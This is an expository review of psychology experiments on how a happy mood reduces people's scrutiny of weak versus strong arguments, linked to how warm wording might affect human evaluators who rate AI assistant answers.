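# Positive mood and the scrutiny of arguments

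## The question, the theory and how scrutiny is measured

Social psychologists who research mood and persuasion study how people's feelings when they encounter a message affect how closely they examine it and whether it changes their minds. In one of the best-known findings, from the late 1980s, experimenters put some people in a happy mood, and those people often agreed with weak arguments about as much as with strong ones. People in a neutral or sad mood agreed more with the strong arguments.

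The finding has become relevant to how AI assistants are trained. The companies that build them ask people to rate answers, or to pick the better of two, and use these judgments to train and rank models. Many of these answers have a warm tone, meaning friendly, empathetic or cheerful wording, whatever the content. If a warm answer improves its reader's mood, and a better mood makes readers less critical, then evaluators may be more likely to miss weak reasoning when the wording is warm. Each step needs its own evidence, and the classic mood experiments address only the effect of mood on how critical readers are.

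### Two ways a message can persuade

In this literature, an attitude is a person's general evaluation of a thing, a person or an issue. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, described two routes by which a message can change an attitude. On the central route, people think carefully about the merits of the information. On the peripheral route, they rely on a simple cue, such as an attractive speaker, and leave the arguments largely unexamined. Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, the other influential account, makes much the same distinction between systematic and heuristic processing.

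Petty and Cacioppo call the thinking on the central route elaboration. A plainer word is scrutiny, meaning how far a person thinks through the content of a message. It comes in degrees. Faced with a Treasury Secretary's plan to reform and raise taxes, one citizen might go to the library, consult tax attorneys and recalculate her own taxes under the new system, while another might back the plan because he trusts the Secretary. Nobody can examine every message as closely as the first citizen does. People scrutinise a message when they have both the motivation (for example, the topic affects them) and the ability (they know something about it and nothing distracts them). When either is missing, cues influence them more.

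A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Systematic and Heuristic Persuasion*, summarises a 1981 experiment that shows the trade-off between analysing arguments and relying on their source. Students with a reason to analyse a set of arguments found strong ones more persuasive than weak ones, and whether the arguments came from a Princeton professor or a high school student made no difference. Students without such a reason found the professor more persuasive than the high school student, and the strength of the arguments did not matter. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, reported a similar result for a magazine advertisement. The quality of its arguments had more effect on undergraduates who felt involved with the product, while whether the endorsers were sports celebrities or average citizens had more effect on those who did not.

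Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argue that there is a single route rather than two separate ones. They identify the idea of two qualitatively different modes as the common core of both models. This dispute has little bearing on the mood experiments, because their main measure shows how much the content of a message mattered to people and doesn't show how many kinds of thinking exist.

### Reading scrutiny from strong and weak arguments

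That measure works as follows. A person who thinks through good reasons for a proposal will mostly have favourable thoughts about it and move towards agreement. If the reasons are bad, the same effort turns up objections. Someone who relies on the speaker's reputation ends up with roughly the same attitude in both cases. So the experimenter writes two versions of a message, one with strong arguments and one with weak arguments for the same conclusion, gives each version to different people, and compares their average attitudes, A. The argument-quality effect is

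D = A(strong) − A(weak)

and researchers read a larger D as more scrutiny. To find out whether a happy mood reduces scrutiny, they compare D between a happy group and a comparison group in a neutral or sad mood:

mood interaction = D(comparison mood) − D(happy)

A positive value means that the happy group distinguished less between strong and weak arguments. Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of one factor (argument quality) depends on the level of another (mood). A main effect of mood would mean that happy people agree more, or less, on average across both versions. The invented numbers below illustrate the difference between the two effects, on a scale from 1 (strongly disapprove) to 9 (strongly approve).

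| Group | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | D | Average of the two | Mood interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison mood | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | – |
| Happy, with a general rise in agreement | 7 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Happy, with a loss of discrimination | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Happy, with both | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

The weak arguments gain one point from a general rise in agreement and one point from a loss of discrimination, so an experimenter who used only a weak message could not tell a more agreeable audience from a less careful one. Schwarz, Bless and Bohner (1990) raise this objection in *Mood and persuasion*, a review that appeared in print the following year. They direct it at a large older literature on persuasion accompanied by music, snacks and other pleasant things. Those studies typically used a single level of message quality, so their results fit several explanations equally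 well.

When an evaluator compares two answers in the same mood, a general rise in agreement adds the same amount to both scores and leaves the difference between them unchanged. A loss of discrimination between strong and weak arguments shrinks that difference, which makes the better answer harder to identify.

The interaction is the difference between D in the happy group and D in the comparison group, so it is harder to measure than D itself. With n people in each of the four groups and a standard deviation of s within groups, the standard error of D is s√(2/n) and that of the interaction is 2s/√n, about 1.4 times as large. With 20 people per group and a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard errors are 0.63 and 0.89 points. A study can therefore find a clear D in the comparison group and no clear D in the happy group without showing that D differs between them.

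### How a typical experiment runs

The experimenter begins with a mood induction. In 1990, Bless and colleagues had participants spend 15 minutes writing a vivid report of a pleasant or an unpleasant event from their lives, supposedly to help construct a "Life-Event Inventory". Other researchers have shown short films. In one experiment that Schwarz and colleagues review, participants watched five minutes of the comedy show *Saturday Night Live*, a film on wine corking, or a report on a summer camp for children with cancer. These methods all produce an incidental mood, one whose cause is unrelated to the message or its topic.

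Participants then rate their mood, usually by answering one question ("How do you feel right now?") on a nine-point scale. The labels "good mood" and "bad mood" can mislead. After the life-event reports, the two groups averaged 7.0 and 6.1, where 9 meant very good, so even the "bad mood" group was above the middle of the scale. The films had a larger effect, with averages of 7.2, 6.0 and 4.1 on a scale from sad to happy. Schwarz (2010), in *Feelings-as-Information Theory*, warns that detailed emotion terms in the mood check prompt people to ask what caused their feeling, which can eliminate the effect the experimenter is looking for.

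Participants then receive the message, which is presented as part of a second, unrelated study so that they do not connect it with the mood task. The message is normally counterattitudinal, meaning that it argues for something its audience opposes. In the experiments of Bless and colleagues, German students heard a tape recording that argued for higher student services fees. They then rated their attitude on a scale like the one in the table above and recommended a fee in deutschmarks. Another group, which received neither the mood induction nor the message, provided a baseline.

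Finally, participants list the thoughts they had in response to the message, and coders sort these into favourable, unfavourable, and neutral or irrelevant. If attitudes depend on argument quality because people scrutinised the arguments, participants should list more favourable thoughts after the strong version and more unfavourable ones after the weak version.

Thought listing can also help distinguish between different processes that lead to similar attitudes. Petty and Briñol (2015), in *Emotion and persuasion*, describe an experiment in which a pen advertisement was placed in either a humorous or a neutral television programme. Some participants expected to choose a pen as a free gift afterwards, which gave them a reason to think about the advertisement, while the rest expected to choose coffee. The humorous programme made both groups like the pen more. It did this by making thoughts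 more favourable in the group expecting a pen, whereas its effect on the other group did not depend on their thoughts.

### Feelings-as-information theory

The theory that has guided much of this research began as an explanation of why people feel better about their lives on some days than on others. In 1983, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed that people use their current feelings as evidence when they make a judgment. They supported this with a telephone survey in which people reported more satisfaction with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones.

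In the 2010 version of the theory, Schwarz assumes that people use their feelings as a source of information and give a feeling more weight the more informative it seems for the task at hand. People notice their feelings more readily than the sources of those feelings, so they tend to assume that whatever they feel is about whatever they are attending to. If Tom meets Susan on a sunny day, for example, he may think she is the reason he feels good when the reason is the weather. This mistake is more likely with moods than with emotions, because an emotion such as anger has an object and a fairly sharp onset, while a good mood is diffuse and people can link it to almost anything. Once people trace a feeling to an unrelated source, rightly or wrongly, they discount it. Psychologists call it misattribution when people attribute a feeling to something other than its real source, and experimenters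 can induce it deliberately.

People also draw different conclusions from the same feeling depending on the question they are trying to answer. In an experiment by Martin and colleagues that Schwarz cites, happy and sad participants listed birds. When the question was whether they were satisfied with what they had accomplished, happy participants took their good mood for satisfaction and stopped sooner than sad ones. Happy participants went on longer when the question was whether they were enjoying the task, because they took their mood for enjoyment.

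Two separate claims about persuasion follow from the theory. The first is that people can ask themselves "How do I feel about it?" instead of working through the evidence, and report the answer as their opinion. On the measures above, this would show as a main effect of mood, meaning that happy people would like the proposal more, whatever the arguments for it.

Schwarz (1990), in *Feelings as information*, later made the second claim, that affective states also influence which strategy people use to process information. People usually feel bad when something threatens them or they don't get a result they hoped for, and good when neither is the case. A bad mood can therefore signal that the situation is problematic and needs close attention to detail, and a good mood that it is benign. This second claim implies an interaction because it concerns how carefully people examine the arguments.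 The two effects can also occur together. A happy person who sees no need to examine the arguments still needs some basis for an opinion and can use the good mood itself, which would produce the last row of the table of invented numbers.

Bless and colleagues had expected sad participants to be the inattentive ones, reasoning that an unexplained bad mood sets people searching for its cause, but their data showed the opposite. Schwarz and Bless then widened the theory to account for this and similar results. Because these results prompted the wider theory, they cannot also serve as independent tests of it. Those tests have to come from later work that examined the theory's further consequences.

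In 1991 Schwarz and Bless allowed that happy people might be less able to think analytically. By 2010 Schwarz held that happy people are both able and willing to do so, but that their mood gives them no sign that they need to. On this later view, an evaluator explicitly told to check an answer for errors should be less affected than a casual reader. Schwarz also extended the claim beyond moods to other signs that all is well, including a speaker's smiling face and text that is easy to read. If that is right, warm wording could reduce scrutiny even when it doesn't change the reader's mood.

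Experimenters use incidental moods, which come from something other than what people are judging, to separate the feeling from the qualities of the thing judged. But an evaluator's pleasure at a friendly answer comes from the answer itself. Schwarz holds that people use both kinds of feeling in the same way, but the classic experiments did not test this, so applying their results to evaluators is an inference.

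### Five hypotheses and their predictions

Schwarz and colleagues set out five hypotheses about how mood might affect persuasion. These hypotheses predict different patterns in attitudes and thoughts.

The first hypothesis is that mood is itself a peripheral cue. People may come to like a proposal because they encountered it alongside something pleasant, as in classical conditioning, or they may mistake their good mood for a reaction to the message, which is the verdict claim again. The second hypothesis is that a happy mood makes happy material easier to recall, so more positive associations come to mind during the message or when people later think back to it.

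The third is a change in criteria. People in a bad mood may simply be harsher judges. In the simplest case, this would lower agreement with strong and weak messages alike, but it can also look like a loss of scrutiny if people accept any argument above some threshold of plausibility and treat all accepted arguments the same. If a weak argument has a plausibility of 3 and a strong one has 7, a sad person with a threshold of 5 accepts only the strong one, and a happy person with a threshold of 2 accepts both equally. To check for this, experimenters can ask participants how good the arguments were, since a change in criteria should also show in those ratings.

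The last two hypotheses concern scrutiny directly. Mood may alter people's motivation to think the message through, or their capacity to do so.

| Hypothesis | Attitudes in a good mood, compared with a bad one | Listed thoughts in a good mood |
|---|---|---|
| Mood as a cue | More agreement with both versions; D the same | No difference |
| Mood-congruent memory | More agreement with both versions; D the same | More favourable, if the associations concern the content |
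| Changed criteria | More agreement with both versions; smaller D only with a threshold | More support and fewer objections for both versions |
| Motivation | Smaller D: strong arguments persuade less, weak ones more | Less difference between the two versions |
| Capacity | Smaller D, if good moods take up more capacity than bad ones | Less difference between the two versions |

Timing can also help distinguish some of these explanations. For people to mistake their mood for their opinion, they must be in that mood when they give the opinion, whereas for mood to change their criteria, they must be in it while they take in the message. In most of the experiments, the message was short and the attitude question came straight after it, so people were probably in the same mood at both points.

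The motivation and capacity hypotheses lead to the same basic pattern, so an experimenter has to add another manipulation to separate them. An instruction to attend to the arguments should help people who lack motivation but not people who lack capacity. Extra time should help only those who lack capacity.

The five roles don't exclude one another, and Petty and Briñol assign several of them to different levels of thinking. When circumstances keep thinking low, an emotion acts as a simple cue. When circumstances keep thinking high, the emotion can bias the thoughts that come to mind, or people can weigh the emotion itself as evidence. Emotion affects how much people think only when nothing else has fixed the level of thinking. It is therefore an open question whether mood would reduce scrutiny in an evaluator who has to work carefully, or would instead bias her thoughts.

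### Three explanations for reduced scrutiny

Three explanations have dominated the debate over why happy people might scrutinise arguments less. Two concern motivation and one concerns capacity.

The explanation Schwarz and his colleagues favour is the safe-environment signal, which applies the second claim of feelings-as-information theory to persuasion. People take their good mood as a sign that their situation is unproblematic and see little need for effort unless some other goal requires it. They may also be more willing to take risks, including relying on a rule of thumb. Because people treat the mood as evidence, it should lose its influence once they attribute it to something irrelevant. Schwarz and colleagues also expect it to be easier to get happy people to think carefully than to get sad people to stop, since ignoring a sign of trouble is the more dangerous mistake.

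According to the capacity explanation, happy people would examine the message if they could, but their minds are busy with other things. The proposed reason is that positive material in memory is more extensive and more closely interconnected than negative material. A good mood therefore brings up many pleasant thoughts, most of them irrelevant to the message, which leave less room for the arguments. But one can argue the reverse just as plausibly, because bad events send people looking for explanations, which also takes up capacity.

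The idea of mood maintenance goes back to Alice Isen and her colleagues, who suggested that people in a good mood avoid mental effort that could interfere with it. On this account, happy people can examine a message and may even see a reason to, but they do not want to spoil their mood. How much they scrutinise the message should then depend on how pleasant they expect the thinking to be, and a gloomy or disagreeable message should put them off more than a cheerful one.

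## Experiments in which happy participants treated weak arguments like strong ones

### The student-fee experiments

Bless and colleagues published two experiments on student services fees in 1990. In the first, 87 women at a German university did the life-event task and then heard the strong or the weak version of the taped message. The experimenters told some of them to evaluate the arguments, which made the happy participants distinguish more sharply between strong and weak arguments. They told the others that the study was about language comprehension. The figures below come from this second group, so they show how much people scrutinize a message when nobody asks them to.

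| Measure | Happy, strong arguments | Happy, weak arguments | Sad, strong arguments | Sad, weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of higher fees (1 to 9) | 4.6 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Recommended fee (deutschmarks) | 51.11 | 56.43 | 54.00 | 48.75 |
| Share of favourable thoughts | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Share of unfavourable thoughts | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.59 |

The approval ratings give these argument-quality effects:

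D(sad) = 5.4 − 3.0 = 2.4

D(happy) = 4.6 − 4.7 = −0.1

mood interaction = 2.4 − (−0.1) = 2.5

Students in the baseline group averaged 3.3. Strong arguments therefore moved sad participants about two points towards the proposal, and weak arguments did not move them at all. Happy participants were 1.3 points above the baseline after strong arguments and 1.4 points after weak ones, and both shifts were statistically significant.

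The recommended fees show a similar pattern. Sad participants suggested 5.25 marks more after strong arguments than after weak ones, while happy participants suggested 5.32 marks less. No theory of persuasion predicts the happy participants' result, and it may just be chance, since each group had only about ten women.

The thoughts participants listed help to explain their attitudes. Mood did not affect how many thoughts they listed, but the happy participants' thoughts depended much less on how good the arguments were. Among sad participants, the share of favourable thoughts was 25 percentage points higher after strong arguments than after weak ones, and the share of unfavourable thoughts was 24 points lower. Among happy participants, neither share differed by more than 5 points.

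Happy participants agreed less than sad ones after strong arguments (4.6 against 5.4), whereas the cue and memory hypotheses both predict that they would agree more, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Both mood groups rated the strong arguments as better than the weak ones when the experimenters asked about quality directly. This counts against the hypothesis that happy participants had a lower threshold for accepting arguments, although a lower threshold could produce the observed attitudes. Schwarz and colleagues conclude that these hypotheses cannot explain the interaction between mood and argument strength, though they may hold in other settings.

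Happy participants agreed 1.7 points more with weak arguments than sad participants did, and 0.8 points less with strong ones. If happiness had only made people distinguish less between weak and strong arguments, both shifts would have been 1.25 points, so the remaining 0.45 points look like a small general rise in agreement. That rise may be chance, since Schwarz and colleagues report no main effect of mood in these experiments. They conclude that a cheerful audience helps a speaker with a weak case and hurts one with a strong case. The speaker with a strong case may lose more than the immediate ratings show, because opinions that people reach through scrutiny tend to last longer.

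It is unclear what the happy participants based their opinions on. At least half of the thoughts they listed were unfavourable, yet they moved towards the proposal. Sad participants who heard the weak arguments listed a similar share of unfavourable thoughts (0.59) and did not move. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that the happy participants may have based their opinions on their good mood itself, but the experiment did not vary what participants thought their mood was about, so it cannot test this.

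### Adding a distraction

Participants listed their thoughts after rating their attitudes, so they may have listed thoughts that justified the opinions they had already given. Bless and colleagues therefore tested the role of thinking more directly in a second experiment, with 75 other women. They used the same mood task and tape, but half of the participants also had to solve simple arithmetic problems, shown on slides, while they listened.

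Earlier research had established that when attentive listeners are distracted, they can still follow a message but produce fewer favourable thoughts about strong arguments and fewer objections to weak ones, so the two versions have more similar effects on them. Arithmetic should therefore reduce D for sad participants if they reach their opinions by thinking the arguments through, but make no difference to D for happy participants if they are not doing so.

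Without the arithmetic, the results repeated those of the first experiment. Strong arguments persuaded sad participants and weak ones did not, while happy participants moved moderately towards the proposal after either version. With the arithmetic, strong arguments persuaded sad participants no more than weak ones did, and the attitudes of happy participants stayed much the same. The arithmetic also significantly reduced the effect of argument quality on sad participants' thoughts, but left happy participants' thoughts unchanged.

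Even the distracted participants could tell strong arguments from weak ones when asked to rate them, which suggests that the arithmetic had not made them miss the message. Recognizing that an argument is poor seems to take less effort than working out what it implies for one's own opinion, and the arithmetic apparently interfered only with working out the implications.

The experiment gives good evidence that sad participants' opinions depended on thinking. The evidence about happy participants is weaker, because their D was already close to zero and could not fall much. The result also doesn't show why happy participants gave the arguments so little thought, since it fits both the motivation and the capacity hypotheses, as Schwarz and colleagues accept.

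### Why a neutral group matters

Both fee experiments compared happy participants with sad ones. The baseline group heard no message, so it shows what students thought of the fees beforehand but provides no value of D. The interaction of 2.5 points could therefore mean that happiness removed scrutiny, that sadness added it, or both. Happiness alone would explain the interaction if people in an ordinary mood would have had a D of 2.4 under the same conditions, and sadness alone would explain it if their D would have been about zero. Any value in between would mean that both moods had an effect.

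Feelings-as-information theory allows for all of these, and sadness could plausibly have caused much of the effect. Because the participants believed they were in a study of language comprehension, people in an ordinary mood might also have paid little attention to the arguments. But the "sad" participants' average mood was still above the middle of the scale, at 5.5 even in the second experiment, so they may have been close to an ordinary mood.

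The distinction matters for evaluators because they compare warm answers with plainly worded ones, and a plain answer is unlikely to make anyone sad. If sadness had produced the whole difference in the fee experiments, those experiments would give no evidence on whether a pleasant mood makes readers less careful.

In *Cognitive mediation of positive affect in persuasion* (1987), Leila Worth and Diane Mackie compared happy participants with others whose mood they had not altered. Participants read a message with nine arguments, believing it came from a conference delegate. According to Schwarz and colleagues, only participants in an ordinary mood scrutinised the arguments.

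Mackie and Worth (1989), in *Processing deficits and the mediation of positive affect in persuasion*, repeated the comparison while controlling reading time. The message appeared on a computer screen, and some participants had only enough time to read it once. Under this limit, strong arguments persuaded readers in a neutral mood more than weak ones did, while happy readers did not distinguish between the two versions. Mackie and Worth found this with two ways of inducing the mood and two political or social issues, so it is unlikely to depend on one mood task or one set of arguments. The difference between the mood groups disappeared when readers could take as long as they liked.

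Worth and Mackie compared happy participants with participants in a neutral mood, so sadness cannot explain this result. Happiness reduced scrutiny below its ordinary level, at least for people who had to read quickly. Because the experiments had no sad group, they do not show whether sadness raises scrutiny above that level.

### A request at a telephone booth

A field study in a German city also compared happy people with people in an ordinary mood. Gerd Bohner, one of the psychologists who ran the fee experiments, described it at a conference in 1988. Of 52 people who wanted to use a public telephone, half found a one-mark coin in the booth, worth about half a US dollar. Pretests had shown that finding the coin improved people's mood. Before the participants could make their call, a woman working for the experimenter asked to go first. She told some of them that she had to reach her boss,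 who would be in his office for only another five minutes. She gave the others no plausible reason.

| | Agreed when she gave a reason | Agreed when she gave no plausible reason | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coin | 92% | 39% | 53 points |
| Found a coin | 75% | 50% | 25 points |

About two thirds of people agreed to the request, whether or not they had found a coin. The reason given for the request significantly affected agreement only among those who had found nothing. Schwarz and colleagues take this to suggest that happy people pay less attention to the quality of a request.

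The interaction was not significant, however. It amounts to 28 percentage points, but with about 13 people in each of the four groups, its standard error is roughly 24 points, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance if mood had no effect on how much the reason mattered. The reason also still made a sizeable difference of 25 points among happy people. The study is useful mainly because it took place outside the laboratory, among people who did not know they were being studied, and because its results point in the same direction as those of the more controlled experiments.

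### Whether happy people rely on cues instead

If happy people scrutinise arguments less, the two-route models suggest that they should rely more on simple cues, such as the source's expertise. Worth and Mackie tested this in 1987 and again in one of their 1989 experiments by giving participants a short description that made the source seem more or less expert. Happy readers relied on expertise somewhat more than readers in a neutral mood, but the effect was small and only marginally significant.

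Schwarz and colleagues offer two reasons why the description of the source might have had so little effect. First, participants read a single piece of information about the source before eight or nine arguments, and may no longer have had it in mind when they gave their opinion. In one experiment, the strength of the arguments even affected how expert the source seemed more than the description did. Second, the instructions asked participants to attend to how delegates represent their constituents. This could have led happy readers to use the delegate's style of presentation as a cue instead, and the experimenters did not vary that style. Both reasons are plausible, but they were proposed after the results were known.

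Bohner, Crow, Erb and colleagues (1992), in *Affect and persuasion*, made the cue much harder to overlook. They gave 64 people good or bad feedback on a fictitious vocational aptitude test, which led to average moods of 6.5 and 4.8 on the nine-point scale. The experimenter then left each person alone in a hall to wait for a supposed second study. A woman wearing the name tag of an invented organisation for disabled students came up and asked for a donation. She did not know which feedback the person had received. She said the money would pay either for wheelchair ramps, which the researchers treated as the strong argument, or for a separate library for disabled students, the weak one. The cue was a list of either 2 or 19 earlier contributors. Everyone had at least five marks in small change, because the experimenter had just paid them for taking part.

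| List of donors | Purpose | Happy: share who gave | Sad: share who gave | Happy: average gift (marks) | Sad: average gift (marks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 names | Ramps (strong) | 100% | 88% | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| 2 names | Library (weak) | 100% | 25% | 2.30 | 0.50 |
| 19 names | Ramps (strong) | 88% | 88% | 1.94 | 2.34 |
| 19 names | Library (weak) | 75% | 88% | 2.16 | 2.67 |

With the short list, sad people were much more willing to pay for ramps than for a separate library, while happy people gave to both. This familiar interaction was significant for the share of people who gave, but not for the amounts, which followed the same pattern. The long list made sad people more generous but had no significant effect on happy people, who gave slightly less with 19 names than with 2.

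So the happy participants ignored the cue as well as the argument. Sad participants also remembered more details of the encounter, which suggests that they paid closer attention to the whole situation, including the list. On this evidence, a happy mood reduces interest in information of any kind, and even an obvious cue affects only people who pay attention to it.

The numbers support this conclusion less firmly than the description suggests. Each percentage comes from a group of eight people. In seven of the eight groups, at least six people gave something, while only two gave in the group of sad people who saw the short list and heard about the library. Nearly every happy person donated, which left little room for the purpose or the list to affect how many gave. Psychologists have often found that happy people are more helpful, and people who give to almost any request may look as if they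 had not examined it. The size of the gifts is more informative because most people could have given more, and the happy groups' averages were all between 1.94 and 2.30 marks.

Schwarz and colleagues try to reconcile these results with Worth and Mackie's by comparing how many arguments each message contained. The woman in the hall gave only one argument. A careful person might find that too little to decide on and look for further evidence, such as how many others had given. With eight or nine arguments, a careful reader has enough to decide on and doesn't need the speaker's credentials, but a happy reader may find so many arguments tiresome and rely on the credentials instead. If so, cues should influence sad people less and happy people more as a message gets longer. Testing this would require varying both the number of arguments and the strength of the cue in the same study, which neither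 group had done.

### Anger compared with sadness

In most of these experiments the unpleasant mood was sadness or something close to it, which leaves open whether any unpleasant feeling makes people more careful. *Influences of happy, sad and angry moods on the processing of persuasive communication* (Bohner and colleagues, 1993) compared these three moods among 64 people, who then read strong or weak arguments for adding fluoride to drinking water. The arguments appeared all at once in a diagram, so participants could look at them in any order.

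Argument quality influenced the attitudes of angry people most and happy people least, with sad people in between. The result for happy people matched the earlier finding, this time with a new topic and a visual message. The difference between angry and sad people is harder to explain with a theory based only on whether a mood is good or bad. If all unpleasant feelings signaled equally that something is wrong, anger and sadness should have similar effects when they are equally strong.

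Angry people also seem to have reached their opinions differently from sad people, judging by the thoughts they listed and their own descriptions of how they had dealt with the arguments. Bohner and colleagues mention that anger may affect people differently when they take in a message than when they form a judgment. If so, the larger effect of argument quality on angry people doesn't necessarily mean that they examined the arguments more closely than sad people did.

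### Mood while reading and mood while judging

In two experiments published in 1992, Herbert Bless, Diane Mackie and Norbert Schwarz separated the effect of mood during the message from its effect during the judgment. Schwarz and colleagues also describe these experiments in their review.

The first experiment used the life-event task and the student-fee messages again. Some participants wrote about a happy or sad event before hearing the message. Others heard the message in a neutral mood and wrote about the event afterwards, just before giving their opinion. Everyone waited 15 minutes between the message and the attitude question, which was long enough for an early mood to fade. To stop people from making up their minds while listening, the experimenters presented the message as material for a language test and asked about its linguistic features.

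| Time of the mood task | Mood | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the message | Happy | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| Before the message | Sad | 4.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Before the judgment | Happy | 5.2 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Before the judgment | Sad | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

When the mood came before the message, the earlier result appeared again, with a mood interaction of 2.0 points. Since the mood had faded by the time people gave their opinion, it must have affected how they took in the message. When the mood came before the judgment, the interaction reversed to −2.1 points. Everyone distinguished between strong and weak arguments, but happy people did so the most. Of the four groups, they approved of the proposal most after strong arguments and least after weak ones. The fees they recommended also differed more between strong and weak arguments (54.33 against 46.50 marks)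 than those recommended by sad people (50.50 against 48.30).

Bless, Mackie and Schwarz argue that this result supports the claim that happy people think less, though it first seems to contradict it. Someone who has already heard a message can form an opinion by recalling the individual arguments and weighing them again, or by relying on a general impression, such as that the arguments were pretty good. Relying on the impression takes less effort and leads to a more extreme opinion, because a person who goes back over a strong message will remember some of its less convincing points, and these moderate her view. Other researchers had found similar effects outside persuasion. People judged others more extremely when they knew less about them, and people under time pressure relied more on a single prominent fact. On this explanation, happy people had the larger D because they relied on the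 impression, and sad people had the smaller one because they went back to the details.

The explanation requires people to have formed an impression of the arguments, although the instructions were meant to keep them from forming an opinion while listening. This is possible, because people can notice that an argument is poor without deciding what they think about student fees. But the first experiment did not measure whether they had formed such an impression.

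In the second experiment, the researchers had half of the participants form a general impression of the arguments by rating their quality after the message. The other half said how many different arguments they had heard, which took almost twice as long and directed their attention to the individual points. All participants then watched one of the three films described earlier, which put them in a happy, neutral or sad mood, and gave their opinion.

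| Task after the message | Mood at judgment | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the quality of the arguments | Happy | 5.9 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Rate the quality of the arguments | Neutral | 6.0 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Rate the quality of the arguments | Sad | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Count the arguments | Happy | 3.9 | 4.1 | −0.2 |
| Count the arguments | Neutral | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
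| Count the arguments | Sad | 4.1 | 3.1 | 1.0 |

Happy people had a D of 2.7 when the task made a general impression available and about zero when it did not. Sad people had a D of 1.0 in both cases, which is consistent with their going back to the individual arguments even when they had a general impression. People in a neutral mood seem to have used whatever the task had made easiest to recall. It is not clear what happy people used when they had no general impression. They may have gone by the number of arguments they had just counted or by their own good mood, but the experiment could not test either possibility.

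The neutral group also corrects an impression left by the first experiment, in which happy people had a much larger D than sad people if the mood came just before the judgment. In this experiment, among people who had rated the arguments, the happy group's D was only 0.5 points above the neutral group's, while the sad group's was 1.2 points below it, so most of the difference between happy and sad people came from the sad group's lower D. Among people who had counted the arguments, however, the happy group differed from the other two.

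These results show that the meaning of D depends on the timing of the mood. A larger D indicates more scrutiny if people are in the mood while they take in the message, but if the mood comes afterwards, it can also mean that they are relying on a verdict they reached earlier. In the standard experiments, the mood probably lasted through both listening and answering, and D still shrank. A likely reason is that happy participants had not formed a clear verdict on the arguments while listening, so they had none to use when they answered. An evaluator who scores an answer right after reading it is in a similar position if the answer opens warmly. If a friendly remark comes only at the end, she has already read the reasoning in her ordinary mood, and the experiments give less reason to expect that she will miss its weaknesses.

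## Experiments that separate inability from unwillingness to think

Happy participants may have treated weak arguments like strong ones because they could not think the message through, or because they saw no reason to. The experiments with sad and neutral comparison groups fit both explanations. An experimenter can distinguish between them by making it easier for participants to think the message through or by giving them a reason to, but not both at once.

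Schwarz and colleagues reasoned that if pleasant thoughts crowd out the message, telling a happy person to concentrate won't help, but extra time lets her go back to what she missed. If she instead sees no need to think, the instruction gives her a reason to, while extra time alone should make little difference.

| Change to the experiment | If happy people lack capacity | If happy people see no need to think |
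|---|---|---|
| Instruction to evaluate the arguments, no extra time | D stays small | D rises |
| Extra time, no added reason to use it | D rises | D stays small |

D is again the argument-quality effect. By 1991 researchers had tried both changes in separate experiments, and happy people distinguished between strong and weak arguments after either change.

### More time to read

Mackie and Worth found that happy readers failed to distinguish between strong and weak arguments when they had time to read a speech only once. The researchers let other participants read it for as long as they wanted. Happy readers in this group spent longer on the speech than readers in a neutral mood, and strong arguments persuaded them more than weak ones.

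The thoughts that readers listed showed the same change. With unlimited time, happy and neutral readers had similar patterns of thoughts. Both groups also showed a similar link between how favourable their thoughts about the content were and how far their attitudes moved, as one would expect if both were basing their opinions on the arguments.

Mackie and Worth concluded that a good mood reduces people's capacity to process a message. They argued that happy readers must have been willing to think, because they spent more time on the speech when they were free to stop. Since the extra time restored their scrutiny, limited capacity must have reduced it under time pressure.

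Schwarz and colleagues object that the two conditions may have differed in more than time. An experimenter who tells people that they can read a speech for as long as they like may also imply that she wants a carefully considered response. Telling them that they will have just enough time to read it once suggests that a quick impression will do. Unlimited time would then work much like an instruction to pay attention, and the result would fit the motivational explanation after all.

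This objection can explain why D rose, but it explains the reading times less well. Happy and neutral readers received the same hint to read carefully. If happy readers had their full capacity and lacked only a reason to use it, they should have needed about as long as neutral readers to reach the same level of scrutiny. They took longer, which suggests that they accomplished less per minute of reading.

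But people can spend time in front of a text without working on it, and total reading time doesn't show what they were doing. Readers may have spent some of the extra time daydreaming, which would support the capacity explanation, or enjoying the task, which would not. In the bird-listing experiment described earlier, happy people kept going longer than sad people when they asked themselves whether they were enjoying it. Readers who can stop whenever they like may ask themselves the same question.

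### An instruction to evaluate the arguments

In the first student-fee experiment, the researchers made the opposite change by telling half of the participants to evaluate the arguments. Everyone, including those who believed they were in a language study, heard the same tape at the same speed, so nobody could make up for a lack of capacity by listening longer.

Students in the baseline group, who heard no message, recommended a fee of 48.44 marks.

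| Measure | Happy, strong arguments | Happy, weak arguments | Sad, strong arguments | Sad, weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended fee (deutschmarks) | 53.98 | 47.78 | 59.29 | 45.63 |
| Share of favourable thoughts | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Share of unfavourable thoughts | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

Strong but not weak arguments now moved happy participants significantly towards higher fees. Their approval ratings led to the same conclusion. Schwarz and colleagues take this as support for the motivational explanation, because an instruction could hardly have overcome a severe shortage of capacity while the tape ran at a fixed speed. They add that a bad mood seems to have the same effect as an instruction, since sad participants distinguished between strong and weak arguments whether or not they were asked to evaluate them.

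The recommended fees support a more modest conclusion. They give these argument-quality effects, in marks:

| Group | Language study | Told to evaluate the arguments | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | −5.32 | 6.20 | 11.52 |
| Sad | 5.25 | 13.66 | 8.41 |
| Mood interaction (sad minus happy) | 10.57 | 7.46 | −3.11 |

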